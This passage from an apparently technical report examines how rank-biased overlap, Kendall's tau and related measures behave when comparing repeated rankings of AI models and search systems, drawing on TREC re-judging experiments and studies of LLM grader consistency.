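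In the six-model example, the complete lists contain the same models, so their overlap is 1 at depth 6 and beyond. Swapping the models in places j and j + 1 reduces the overlap only at depth j, by 1/j, and so lowers RBO by (1 − p)pʲ⁻¹/j.

| Swap | RBO, p = 0.5 | RBO, p = 0.9 | RBO, p = 0.99 | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.867 |
| C/D | 0.958 | 0.973 | 0.997 | 0.867 |
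| E/F | 0.994 | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.867 |

Swapping the top two models lowers RBO by exactly 1 − p, however many models there are. For swaps further down, the reduction grows and then shrinks as p increases, peaking at p = 2/3 for C/D and at p = 0.8 for E/F. A larger p therefore doesn't always make RBO more sensitive to swaps in the lower places. When the safest model is listed first, RBO shares AP correlation's drawback of penalizing the harmless A/B swap most.

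Moffat and colleagues also describe rank-biased alignment, which depends on how far each entry moves rather than how many entries the lists share at each depth. An entry ranked r in one list and s in the other contributes ((1 − p)/p) × p^((r+s)/2), and the upper value adds pⁿ for agreement beyond the n listed entries. For the A/B swap at p = 0.5, the upper value is 0.957 and the RBO is 0.500. Near-ties mostly cause neighbours to swap, so alignment may suit repeated evaluations better, though it also depends on p.

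### When every run ranks the same models

Webber and colleagues designed RBO to handle lists with different entries, work on incomplete lists and give the top more weight. When two runs rank the same ten or twenty models, only the top-weighting is needed, and AP correlation and Vigna's weighted index already provide it. RBO does have the advantage of being symmetric, unlike AP correlation.

RBO also has a problem that rarely matters in search. If the runs rank the same n models, the overlap is 1 at every depth from n onwards, no matter how different the orders are. Those depths have a combined weight of pⁿ⁻¹, so RBO can't fall below that value, which is 0.59 for six models at p = 0.9. RBO is lowest for exactly reversed rankings, and its average for unrelated ones is (1 − pⁿ)/(n(1 − p)).

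| Models | p | Exactly reversed | Unrelated, on average | Top two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.088 | 0.328 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.679 | 0.781 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.512 | 0.651 | 0.900 |
| 20 | 0.5 | under 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.254 | 0.439 | 0.900 |

At p = 0.9, two random orders of six models have an average RBO of 0.78, which could be mistaken for good agreement. At p = 0.99, even a complete reversal of six models has an RBO of 0.964. Applying the familiar tau threshold of 0.9 to RBO, or comparing RBO values from lists of different lengths, will probably lead to the wrong conclusion.

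Leaving out the depths where agreement is guaranteed partly fixes this. Summing only over depths 1 to n − 1 and dividing by 1 − pⁿ⁻¹ lowers the score for six reversed models at p = 0.9 from 0.679 to 0.217, and gives the A/B swap 0.756. Kriebel (2024), in a bachelor's project at Delft University of Technology, developed versions of RBO for cases where more is known about the entries. Kriebel reports that the version for a known, finite set tends to give lower scores and be more sensitive than standard RBO, while the version for lists that share all their entries but have an unknown length tends to give higher scores.

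Software can cause the opposite mistake. Moffat and colleagues' toolkit, rbstar, returns the lower bound as the score, along with the upper bound. The lower bound assumes that every item after the last visible place differs. For two identical rankings of six models at p = 0.9, it is 0.724, even though there are no more models to rank. The upper bound is correct in this case and equals the extrapolated value.

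RBO is more useful when the two lists contain different models, for example because an evaluator added some between runs. But it counts each addition as a disagreement. If a new model G enters in first place and the others keep their order, the top six change from A B C D E F to G A B C D E, and the extrapolated RBO at p = 0.9 is 0.70. To measure run-to-run consistency, it makes more sense to remove G and compare the models that both runs ranked. Ties also need separate treatment in RBO, and Corsi and Urbano found that breaking them by document name inflates the score.

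### The choice of p

The usual objection to RBO is that p is a free choice and can change the conclusion as well as the score. Suppose two evaluators each repeat the six-model evaluation. One gets B A C D E F, which swaps the top two models. The other gets A F E D C B, which keeps the safest model first and reverses the other five.

| Order in the repeat | RBO, p = 0.5 | RBO, p = 0.9 | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
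| B A C D E F | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.867 |
| A F E D C B | 0.754 | 0.851 | −0.333 |

The first evaluator's result is more consistent at p = 0.9, and the second's is more consistent at p = 0.5. Someone who tried several values of p after seeing the results could report whichever one looked better.

Other measures also involve choices about what matters, though these are less visible. Top-k overlap depends just as heavily on k, and tau has no parameter but gives every pair the same weight. In search, researchers can relate the p in rank-biased overlap to how far down a page people read. Its meaning is less clear for a safety team that examines all six models, or for a developer who will deploy only the top one. The developer would learn more from how often first place changes between runs.

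An evaluator who uses RBO can choose p before running anything by deciding how much weight the top places should carry. With p = 0.9, the first three places carry about half the weight, and with p = 0.5 they carry nearly all of it. Reporting RBO at both values, along with tau and the two rankings, takes one line for a short list and shows readers whether the conclusion depends on p.

### Compatibility

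Search researchers also use RBO to score a ranking against an ideal ranking. In *Assessing top-k preferences*, Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020) call this score compatibility. They wanted an alternative to NDCG, a standard score that converts relevance grades into points. Grades often can't separate the best results. For one question about foods that contain iron, human assessors had given 55 passages the top grade, although some were clearly better than others when compared side by side. Clarke and colleagues therefore had people compare passages in pairs to find and order the best five.

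These preferences give the best few passages definite places, but passages further down fall into larger groups of equally good passages, which can be in any order within their group. There is therefore more than one ideal ranking. Compatibility is the highest RBO between a search system's ranking and any of the ideal rankings, so the order in which a system lists equally good passages doesn't lower its score. Clarke and colleagues found that compatibility detected significant differences between modern neural search systems that NDCG did not.

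Compatibility measures quality against human preferences rather than consistency between runs, but its set of acceptable orders would be useful for near-ties. If an evaluator treats A and B as equal, and C and D as equal, the six models have four acceptable orders. The A/B and C/D swaps then both have a compatibility of 1, while the E/F swap has a compatibility of 0.987 for p = 0.9. Deciding which models count as equal requires an estimate of the noise in their scores, which can't be obtained from the two rankings alone.

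## What the measures assume about uncertainty in a ranking

Tau, top-k overlap and RBO compare only the order of the models in two runs, not the gaps between their scores. *Uncertainty in Ranking* (Rising, 2021) points out that estimated ranks are a deterministic function of the estimated scores, so any uncertainty in a ranking must come from the scores. An evaluator who keeps only the order cannot tell which parts of it are uncertain.

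Two evaluations can therefore differ a great deal even when the tau between them is 1. In *When Rank Order Isn't Enough*, Kutlu, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) imagine two evaluations that rank three search systems in the same order. Every pair of systems differs significantly in one evaluation, but no pair does in the other, so the second hasn't really distinguished the systems. In the 11 TREC collections they examined, between 22% and 37% of system pairs did not differ significantly.

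Tau can also fall below 1 without any important change in the ranking. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012), a report on a small search evaluation, compares system rankings across 5,000 random pairs of judgment sets. Average tau was about 0.93 for two common measures of search quality, but none of the swaps between systems was statistically significant.

Gao, Bagdouri and Oard argue that rank correlation suits scores for which only the order matters, but that for many evaluation scores the size of the gaps matters too. Pearson correlation, computed on the scores instead of the ranks, accounts for gaps. Suppose that in each of the three swaps from the six-model example, the two models exchange scores exactly.

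| Swap | Tau | Pearson correlation of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A/B | 0.867 | 0.9999 |
| C/D | 0.867 | 0.9997 |
| E/F | 0.867 | 0.525 |

Pearson correlation separates the serious reversal from the harmless ones, but it would still be 1 if every model's unsafe-response rate doubled between the runs. It also depends heavily on model F, whose rate of 30% is far from all the others.

### Unseen places and tied models

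RBO can express uncertainty about the unseen part of a list, through its residual, and about the order of tied entries. A tie can mean that two entries share a place, as two football teams with the same number of points do, or that their order is unknown. Two models with six unsafe responses each on 150 prompts probably have slightly different underlying rates, but the evaluation hasn't shown which is lower.

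Corsi and Urbano describe three variants of RBO for rankings with ties. The variants differ only at depths that split a group of tied models.

- The w-variant, which Webber and colleagues suggested in their original paper, treats tied models as truly equal and gives them all the top place in their group. The top d may then contain more than d models. If it contains S models in one run and L in the other, and X of them are in both, the overlap is 2X/(S + L).
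- The a-variant treats the order within a tie as unknown and averages the overlap over all possible orders. If a tie covers places t to b, each model in it is among the top d in a share c = (d − t + 1)/(b − t + 1) of the orders. For models entirely above or below the cutoff, c is 1 or 0. The overlap is the sum of c₁ × c₂ over all models, divided by d, where c₁ and c₂ are a model's shares in the two runs.
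- The b-variant follows tau-b. It uses the same sum but divides it by √(sum of c₁²) × √(sum of c₂²), which corrects for the information lost through ties.

If the first run gives A B C D E F and the second gives the same order except that A and B tie, only the overlap at depth 1 changes. The table also shows the case where A and B tie in both runs.

| Variant | Overlap at depth 1, tie in one run | RBO, p = 0.9 | Overlap at depth 1, tie in both runs | RBO, p = 0.9 |
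|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.667 | 0.967 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0.500 | 0.950 | 0.500 | 0.950 |
| b | 0.707 | 0.971 | 1 | 1 |

With the tie in one run, the a-variant gives 0.950, the average of the RBO with A listed first (1) and with B listed first (0.900). Under this variant, a ranking with ties scores below 1 when compared with itself, which makes sense if the tied models have a real but unknown order that could differ between the runs.

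Corsi and Urbano recommend the w-variant when tied entries are really equal. When the order is unknown, they recommend the a-variant to find the expected result of breaking ties at random, and the b-variant to correct for the ties. Statisticians meant the corresponding versions of tau for slightly different purposes, tau-a for comparing a ranking with a reference and tau-b for comparing two rankings when neither is the reference. Neither of two runs of one evaluation is a reference, so the b-variant is the natural choice for comparing them.

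How ties are treated often makes little difference to RBO. Among 9,256 pairs of TREC rankings that contained ties, treating ties explicitly changed RBO by more than 0.01 in about 12% of comparisons. In synthetic rankings with about half of the entries tied, it did so in about 70%.

A single value also doesn't show how much the unknown order of tied entries could change the score. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *How do Ties Affect the Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Overlap?*, calculate the lowest and highest values that any order of the tied entries could give. In their example, two lists with six visible entries and no ties have an RBO between 0.619 and 0.747 at p = 0.8, depending on the unseen entries. When some of the visible entries are tied, there are 72 possible pairs of orders, and the visible part's contribution alone ranges from 0.337 to 0.711.

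Like the residual, these bounds leave out noise in the scores. If A scores 4.0% and B scores 4.2% in a run, the bounds show no uncertainty because the models aren't tied, even though 39% of runs would put them in the wrong order.

An evaluator could treat near-ties as ties, and Corsi and Urbano list measurements too noisy to order as a possible cause of a tie. As with compatibility, this requires an estimate of the noise. Near-ties also don't always form separate groups, because A may be close to B and B to C while A and C are clearly different. Kutlu and colleagues had this problem when they grouped TREC systems that did not differ significantly, and had to build the groups one at a time from the top of the ranking.

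### What noise alone does to tau

If the size of the noise is known, the average tau between two runs that differ only in noise is easy to calculate. Let q be the probability that a single run puts a particular pair of models in the true order. Two independent runs agree on the pair if both are right, with probability q², or both are wrong, with probability (1 − q)². They disagree with probability 2q(1 − q).

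A concordant pair adds 1 to the sum in tau and a discordant pair subtracts 1. The expected contribution of a pair is therefore

1 − 4q(1 − q) = (2q − 1)²,

and expected tau is the average of (2q − 1)² over all pairs. The average is correct even though pairs that share a model are not independent, because expected values always add.

In the six-model example, q is 0.611 for A/B, which contributes 0.050, and 0.714 for C/D, which contributes 0.184. The other 13 pairs have gaps of at least 4.8 points, so q is practically 1 for each. Expected tau is (13 + 0.050 + 0.184)/15 = 0.88.

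This is only slightly higher than 0.867, the expected average if both near-ties were ordered at random. The probability that the two runs rank the same model as safest is 0.611² + 0.389², or about 52%, which is also close to the 50% expected from random ordering.

Expected tau is higher between one run and the true order than between two runs. The true order has no noise, so each pair contributes 2q − 1 instead of (2q − 1)², and the average is 0.91. If all the error is independent between runs, the agreement between two runs understates how close each one is to the true order.

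An evaluator can resolve a near-tie by averaging scores from more runs, but would need 34 to put A ahead of B with 95% probability. If the true rates were exactly equal, q would stay at 0.5 however large the evaluation was, so Rising's method assumes that no two true values are equal.

The expected value is also little help in identifying what caused a particular result. For example, a fault in the scoring script could reverse E and F in the second run while ordinary noise still affects the two near-ties.

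| Tau between the two runs | Probability with noise only | Probability with noise and the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0% |
| 0.867 | 50% | 31% |
| 0.733 | 19% | 50% |
| 0.600 | 0% | 19% |

A tau of 0.867 is weak evidence that the script is not broken, because that value is only 1.6 times as likely without the fault as with it. An evaluator who knew which models were reversed could tell whether the script is broken.

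### Tau depends on which other models are in the list

Expected tau is an average over pairs, so adding easy pairs raises it. If the evaluator adds four models with unsafe-response rates of 45%, 60%, 75% and 90%, the list grows to 45 pairs, of which 43 are easy.

| Models in the list | Pairs | Expected tau | Chance that two runs name the same safest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.05 | 52% |
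| A to D | 6 | 0.71 | 52% |
| A to F | 15 | 0.88 | 52% |
| A to F and the four new models | 45 | 0.96 | 52% |

The noise is the same in every row, and the near-ties remain unresolved. Anyone using the common threshold of 0.9 would still conclude that the evaluation became reliable after the four models were added.

Zuk and colleagues derive a formula that shows the same dependence for large lists. If the true scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the noise has standard deviation σ, expected tau between one run and the true order is (2/π) × arctan(s/σ) on the usual scale from −1 to 1. Between two noisy runs, it is (2/π) × arcsin(s²/(s² + σ²)). When s is three times σ, the two values are 0.80 and 0.71. A more varied set of models increases s and therefore tau, without making the evaluation more precise.

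Systems that are easy to tell apart also raise tau in real comparisons. An earlier study ranked 75 search systems twice, once using human relevance judgments and once using an LLM grader's, and reported a tau of 0.89 between the two rankings. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) repeats the calculation without the 15 lowest-ranked systems, which are easy to tell apart from the rest, and obtains 0.84. The difference is modest, partly because 60 systems remained. In a comparison of six or ten AI models, including one or two old models with little safety training could change tau much more.

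Search researchers often drop the worst quarter of the systems before calculating tau, mainly because some of those systems may be faulty. This removes many of the pairs that are easy to order, but tau still depends on how close the remaining systems' scores are. Two values of tau are comparable only if they come from the same models or from sets with similar gaps between scores.

### Near-ties at the top

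Top-weighted measures give more weight to the near-tie between A and B. The next table compares the average value from noise alone with the value after a repeat that reverses only E and F. The safest model is listed first.

| Measure | Average with noise only | E and F reversed, no other change |
|---|---|---|
| Tau | 0.88 | 0.867 |
| AP correlation | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.987 |
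| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.994 |

Tau is about the same for a repeat with a real error as for an ordinary repeat without one, but AP correlation and RBO are much higher for the repeat with the error.

Weighting the top is easier to justify when the near-ties are further down the ranking. Vigna observes that important entries tend to score similarly under any reasonable method, while the many minor entries shift slightly in rank and lower tau. For data like his web pages, extra weight at the top reduces the effect of noise.

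Leaderboards of AI systems can instead have the smallest gaps at the top. BIRD is a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can turn ordinary questions into database queries. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SALUS* that errors in BIRD's reference answers make it impossible to reliably distinguish the first-ranked system from the next 20. It is worth checking where the gaps are small before choosing a top-weighted measure.

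Top-k overlap depends on the gap between the models ranked k and k + 1. In the six-model example, two runs practically always agree on the top two and on the top four, but the expected overlap of their top threes is only 0.86.

Zuk and colleagues found that top-k overlap was more sensitive to noise than tau, and attributed this to its sharp cutoff. They studied lists of the roughly 1% of candidate genes most closely associated with cancer outcomes. They estimated that it would take data from around 1,000 patients to produce a list that shared half its genes with the true list, while the published lists were based on a few hundred patients at most.

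Someone who has to choose one model may still care about first place, even when it is a near-tie. Zuk and colleagues defend the use of ranks on these grounds. A runner can win an Olympic 100-metre final by a few milliseconds, and a university with a fixed number of places may admit applicants by rank. When only one model can be deployed, the decision is unstable because two runs have a 52% chance of producing the same winner. RBO at p = 0.5 reflects this instability better than tau does.

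The instability makes little difference to the user, though. Someone who deploys whichever model comes first in a single run will choose B 39% of the time, which raises the rate of unsafe responses by an average of 0.08 percentage points, or less than one extra unsafe response per thousand. The instability may matter much more to the developers of A and B if the winner gets a contract or a headline. An evaluator can report both how often first place changes and how much worse the other winner is, which no top-weighted measure shows.

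### What a significance test can reject

The usual significance test for tau can only rule out unrelated orders, and it becomes even easier to pass as the list grows. If the orders are unrelated and there are no ties, the variance of tau is 2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1)), which gives a standard deviation of 0.16 for 20 models. A tau of 0.4 is then significant at the 5% level, even though the two runs order 57 of the 190 pairs differently.

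A more useful hypothesis is that both runs measured the same underlying scores and differ only by noise of a known size. An evaluator can simulate this by adding random noise to the scores twice, ranking the models each time, calculating tau between the two rankings, and repeating this many times. In the six-model example, tau would be 1, 0.867 or 0.733, and an observed value of 0.6 would be good evidence that something besides this noise made the rankings differ.

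Even this test would usually miss the scoring fault described above, because tau falls to 0.6 in only 19% of cases with the fault. Comparing the scores works far better, because the fault changes the difference between E's and F's scores by 30 percentage points from one run to the next, and noise gives that change a standard deviation of only 1 point.

Kutlu and colleagues propose a coefficient that takes significance into account. It averages 1 − P over all pairs of models, where P is a penalty that depends on the order of the two models and on whether the difference between them is significant in each run.

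| The two runs put the pair in | Significant in neither run | Significant in one run | Significant in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same order | 0 | α | 0 |
| opposite orders | β | α + β | 2 |

The user chooses α and β. With α = 0 and β = 2, the coefficient equals tau. With β = 0, swapping A and B does not lower the coefficient if neither run found a significant difference between them, but the E/F reversal still receives the full penalty and lowers it to 0.867. In the example of three search systems that kept the same order but differed significantly in only one evaluation, the coefficient is 1 − α instead of 1.

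This handles near-ties better, but it replaces one sharp boundary with another, because differences just above and just below the significance threshold receive different penalties. The result also depends on two free parameters and on which sources of noise the significance test accounts for.

### Agreement on the same prompts

All the calculations so far treat the true rates as rates on the prompts used. Evaluators usually want to know how models would behave on a much larger population of requests. Suppose instead that A's 4.0% and B's 4.2% are the rates for that population, and that the evaluation samples 150 prompts from it.

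If A and B fail independently, the measured difference between them has a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points under the binomial model of Beyer and colleagues. Run-to-run noise alone would give a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and the choice of prompts alone would give about 2.2 (the variances add). The error from the choice of prompts is the same in every run that uses those prompts.

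The chosen prompts could easily favour B by 2 points. B would then lead by 1.8 points and rank above A in more than 99% of runs, so the runs would almost always agree on the wrong order. Averaged over all the sets of prompts the evaluator might have drawn, two runs would agree about A and B roughly 86% of the time if they used the same set, but only about half the time if they used separately drawn sets.

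Prompt sampling thus makes reruns look more consistent, because the sampled prompts happen to favor one of two models that are nearly tied over the whole population of prompts. The figures are approximate, and they would be less extreme if both models tended to fail on the same prompts, as real models may well do. The relative size of the two kinds of noise also varies between benchmarks.

Researchers can estimate how well a ranking would hold for the whole population of prompts without rerunning the evaluation. Urbano and Marrero (2016) do this for search systems in *Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation between the Test Collection Results*. They estimate the tau between the observed ranking and the true ranking over the whole population of topics, which correspond to prompts. For each pair of systems, they calculate the difference in score on every topic, then use the mean and spread of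 those differences to estimate the probability that the true order is the opposite of the observed one. Expected tau is 1 minus twice the average of these probabilities, and a similar formula gives expected AP correlation.

They tested several ways of estimating the probabilities on 30,000 simulated test collections based on TREC data. The estimates of tau and AP correlation were off by about 0.065 on average with 10 topics and 0.035 with 50, and tended to be slightly too high. All were more accurate than the older approach, which splits the topics in half and compares the two rankings. An evaluator of AI models could use the same method with scores for individual prompts, though it would not detect a grader bias that is the same across all prompts.

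Testing on new prompts doesn't remove an error that the old and new sets share. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 37% of the reference answers in BIRD's public development set are wrong. Correcting them could change the gap between two systems by an amount with a standard deviation of up to 3.1 percentage points, so they treat gaps below 5.1 points as unreliable. From this they calculate that the development ranking should have a tau of about 0.41 with a clean, independent ranking. For the top 30 systems, its tau with the ranking on BIRD's hidden test set was higher, at 0.664.

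They suggest that the hidden set contains similar errors, so the same systems would benefit in both rankings. This is plausible but far from proven. Their estimate of the noise is an upper limit based on worst-case assumptions, and too high an estimate would make the expected tau too low. If they are right, mistakes in the answer key could explain part of a ranking's stability even on entirely new questions.

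## Re-judging experiments in search evaluation

Search researchers rank systems using relevance judgments, an answer key that records which documents people consider relevant to each query. They have directly tested how much the ranking depends on this answer key by asking other people to judge the same documents and then ranking the systems again.

The worry behind these tests, that judges disagree about what is relevant, is old. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) describes a 1956 comparison of two library catalogues, in which each catalogue's team made its own relevance judgments for 98 queries. The teams interpreted the queries differently, and one judged relevance more liberally than the other.

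### Voorhees's experiment

The best-known re-judging experiment is that of Voorhees (1998), who ran it at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which organizes TREC. She republished it as a journal article, *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000). Three people judged documents for each of 48 topics in the TREC-4 collection. The primary assessor judged every document in the topic's pool of search results, and two secondary assessors then judged a sample. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sample contained at most 200 of the relevant documents and 200 of the others. According to NIST, there were 14 assessors in total.

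Voorhees could use any of the three assessors' judgments for each of the 48 topics, which allowed 3⁴⁸ (about 8 × 10²²) possible answer keys. She sampled from these, scored every system by its mean average precision under each sampled key, and compared the resulting rankings. NIST also lists a union set, which counts a document as relevant if any assessor judged it relevant, and an intersection set, which requires all three to agree that it is.

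The assessors disagreed a great deal, but the system rankings hardly changed. Parry and colleagues put the overlap between assessors, the judgments they shared as a fraction of the total, at around 0.4. NIST's *Consistency*, a slide from a talk on the experiment, gives a mean tau of 0.938, so two answer keys ordered only about 3% of system pairs differently on average. The slide reports similar results for other queries, evaluation measures and types of assessor. Parry and colleagues list a tau of 0.890 for the same study, but the study also covered a second collection, TREC-6, so the two figures may describe different comparisons.

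There are good reasons for rankings to be steadier than judgments. A strict assessor tends to lower every system's score on a topic, which leaves the order of the systems unchanged, and one assessor's odd reading of one topic has little effect on an average over 48 topics. Sanderson adds that assessors agree more about the documents that systems rank highly, and average precision gives those documents the most weight.

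NIST repeated the experiment for question answering, with three judges for each of 198 questions. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports a mean tau of 0.963 between system rankings produced by answer keys that each use one judge per question. That corresponds to about 15 reversed pairs of systems, which implies roughly 820 pairs in total, or 41 systems. Mean tau between these rankings and the ranking from the adjudicated key, which NIST treated as the gold standard, was 0.956.

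Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, had assessors judge new search results for the TREC-8 collection and added these judgments to the old ones instead of replacing them. The tau between the old and new rankings was even higher, above 0.99. This is evidence that the original pools had missed little of importance, but it doesn't show how much rankings change when the assessor changes.

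This stability has limits even among human judges. In an experiment that Sanderson describes, Bailey and colleagues compared "gold" judges, who knew the subject and the documents well, with "silver" judges, who knew the subject, and "bronze" judges, who were not subject experts. Silver judgments produced rankings similar to those from gold judgments, but bronze judgments did not. Voorhees's result therefore applies to replacing one competent assessor with another.

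### How 0.9 became a threshold

Voorhees suggested treating two rankings as effectively equivalent when tau is at least 0.9, and according to Sanderson, a number of later researchers adopted the threshold. It was useful because judging relevance takes so much work. Sanderson estimates that the main TREC collection required about 73,000 judgments a year, or 75 person-days. Researchers proposed many shortcuts and tested them by comparing the resulting system rankings with the official ranking. Cormack and colleagues, for example, judged only 10% of the documents in the pool and got an almost identical ranking.

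The 0.9 threshold makes sense if it is tied to the original experiment, where changing the assessor gave a tau of about 0.9. A shortcut that does as well disturbs the ranking about as little as a change of assessor would. But that comparison holds only when both values come from the same systems, so it doesn't justify 0.9 as a general rule.

*Problems with Kendall's Tau* (Sanderson and Soboroff, 2007) showed that decisions based on these thresholds are less reliable than researchers had assumed. The paper's reason, as Sanderson later summarized it, is that a wide range of scores among the systems makes a high tau more likely, as happened when four easy models joined the six-model list. All rank correlations have this property, so switching to Spearman's rho does not help.

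A ranking with a tau of 0.9 can also contain a very serious error. If the best of 40 systems falls to last place and the other 39 keep their order, only 39 of the 780 pairs are reversed, and tau is exactly 0.9.

Something similar happened when Soboroff and colleagues tried to do without assessors. They picked documents at random from those that the systems commonly retrieved and counted them as relevant. Sanderson reports that the resulting ranking correlated fairly well with the official one but put the most effective systems in the middle or near the bottom. Aslam and colleagues later found that this happened because the method rewarded systems for resembling one another, while the best systems had found relevant documents that few others did.

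### The 2025 repetition

Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's study on the TREC 2019 Deep Learning collection, which researchers still use heavily. Its 43 topics are short queries without the longer descriptions that Voorhees's assessors had. The documents are short passages, and assessors grade them on four levels instead of two. Eight academics who work on search did the new judging, with two per topic, and judged an average of about 1,125 passages each.

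The annotators disagreed even more than Voorhees's assessors, partly because the queries were open-ended. One query asked which types of dysarthria, a speech disorder, result from cerebral palsy. One annotator imagined the searcher as a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined a medical reader who already knew the definitions, and rejected nearly every passage. The overlap between the original and new judgments was between 0.11 and 0.19 on the four-level scale. Reducing the grades to relevant or not relevant raised it to between 0.45 and 0.48.

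Mean tau was 0.879 between the official ranking and rankings based only on the new judgments. It was 0.897 when the answer keys mixed old and new judgments, as Voorhees's had. Parry and colleagues conclude that system rankings remain stable when assessors disagree. But both values are slightly below 0.9, and at 0.879 about 6% of system pairs changed order, twice the share in Voorhees's TREC-4 result.

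Systems that use a large language model to order the passages, or that learned from one, moved the most, while traditional systems, which match words, mostly kept their places. Those based on GPT-4o fell significantly when they reordered the results of a simple word-matching search, and were steadier when they started from better results. Parry and colleagues also used Voorhees's swap probability, which is the share of sampled answer keys under which a pair of systems falls in its less common order, so it can't exceed 0.5. An LLM-based system and another neural system often swapped places even when their scores were far apart. The average tau of 0.88 doesn't show that the disagreement is concentrated in the newest systems, which are usually the ones a researcher wants to compare.

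They also asked how high a score on this collection can meaningfully go. They treated the new annotators as search systems, sorted the passages by the annotators' grades, and scored that order against the official judgments. The average of two annotators reached an NDCG of 0.81 for the first ten results, while the best automatic systems reach 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored much higher than 0.81 might have learned the preferences of the original assessors, so the collection can no longer show which of the leading systems is best.

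### Language models as relevance assessors

The main argument for using an LLM to judge relevance follows Voorhees's reasoning. The tau of 0.89 between human and LLM rankings of 75 search systems is about as high as the tau between sets of human judgments in the 2025 repetition. If replacing one person with another is acceptable, replacing a person with a language model should be too, and it is far cheaper.

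The two values come from different systems and topics, so they can't establish that the changes are equally harmless. A fair test would have two groups of people and an LLM grader judge the same documents, and would then compare the human–human tau with the human–LLM tau on the same systems.

The drop to 0.84 without the 15 weakest systems is another reason for caution. The full list has 2,775 pairs, of which about 150 were in opposite orders. The 60 remaining systems form 1,770 pairs, of which about 140 were in opposite orders. The 15 weakest systems therefore added about a thousand pairs but only about ten disagreements. Human and LLM judgments agreed almost perfectly on which systems were bad, but that is easier than ranking the better ones.

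Clarke and colleagues found that many passages of unequal quality share the top grade. Even a grader that reproduced every human grade would therefore give a system no credit for ranking the best of these passages first, so agreement with human grades would not be enough to order the best systems.

The more fundamental objection is that this grading can be circular. Some of the leading search systems use a language model to decide which passages are most relevant, as an LLM grader does. If both use the same model and instructions, and the grader always gives the same judgments, the system's ranking will match the grader's exactly and get a perfect NDCG of 1, whether or not the model is right. By comparison, careful human annotators scored 0.81 against the official human judgments. A better search system would lose points wherever it correctly differed from the grader. The failed attempt to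 do without assessors had a similar flaw, because its answer key also came from systems like those being tested.

Tau over the whole list is a poor way to detect circularity. If one of 75 systems rises from tenth place to first because it shares a model with the grader, only nine pairs change order and tau is still 0.994. Evaluators would need to check separately whether systems related to the grader rank higher than they do under human judgments. Circularity has a limited effect on comparisons of older systems that don't use language models, so the case for LLM judgments is stronger there.

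### What carries over to rankings of AI models

Voorhees's method would work well for AI models. An evaluator could collect verdicts from three graders on every response, then pick one grader at random for each prompt and rank the models, repeating the selection and ranking a few thousand times. The swap probability for each pair of models would show which parts of the order depend on the grader. Unlike tau, a pair's swap probability doesn't change when an easily ranked model is added.

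Her result is much harder to carry over to evaluations of AI models. TREC merges the documents from all systems into one pool for each topic and sorts them by an identification number before the assessor sees them. Each document gets one judgment, which counts equally for every system that returned it. An assessor who likes long documents will therefore affect two systems differently only if one of them returns more long documents. In an evaluation of AI models, each response belongs to a single model, so a bias like the one towards apologetic wording can favour the same model on every prompt.

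TREC also divides the topics among several assessors. With 14 people covering 48 topics, one person's leniency affects only some topics, and no answer key in Voorhees's experiment came entirely from one person. An LLM grader usually judges everything, so its biases don't average out. Replacing the grader for the whole evaluation is therefore a bigger change than any Voorhees made, and it could easily lower tau.

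Search evaluations also collect more judgments per topic than safety evaluations collect per prompt. Assessors in TREC's early years judged an average of 1,464 documents per topic, so a system's score on one topic depends on many judgments. A safety prompt typically gives one verdict per model. A safety evaluation with 150 prompts has three times as many prompts as TREC-4 has topics, but a single changed verdict still moves a model's score by 0.67 percentage points, more than three times the gap between A and B in the six-model example.

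The number of models affects which values of tau are typical. If changing the grader reversed 3% of pairs, as changing assessors did in TREC-4, a ranking of six models would have about half a reversed pair on average. In most comparisons tau would be either 1 or 0.867, and a single comparison couldn't show whether the grader mattered as little as the assessors did. Search researchers could measure the effect of changing assessors more precisely because they had dozens of systems and thousands of possible answer keys to sample from.

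## Repeated runs of the same LLM grader

The re-judging experiments in search changed the assessor, but researchers can also isolate grader noise by having the same grader score the same stored responses again. Studies of this kind from 2026 report agreement from 0.40 to 0.98. The range is wide mostly because the studies measured different things and averaged over very different numbers of items.

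### Why identical requests get different verdicts

One cause of inconsistency between runs is random sampling above temperature zero, which can change both a grader's reasoning and its verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of responses, 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0. At temperature 1, an average of 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the grader's most common verdict on that pair. At temperature 0, the figures were 2.8% and 7.9%. Sampling therefore explains most of GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency but less than half of GPT-4.1-mini's.

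The variation that remains at temperature zero probably starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 1,000 when added from left to right, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but to 1,001 when the two small numbers are added first. Cloud servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the model's additions. The effect on the probabilities is tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally likely pieces of text the model produces. Many graders explain their reasoning before they give a verdict, so one different word early on can lead to a different verdict.

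Two other explanations are specific to large commercial services. Many large models pass each piece of text through only a few of their specialised parts, called experts, and the choice of experts for one request may depend on the other requests in the batch. Providers also spread requests across different generations of hardware.

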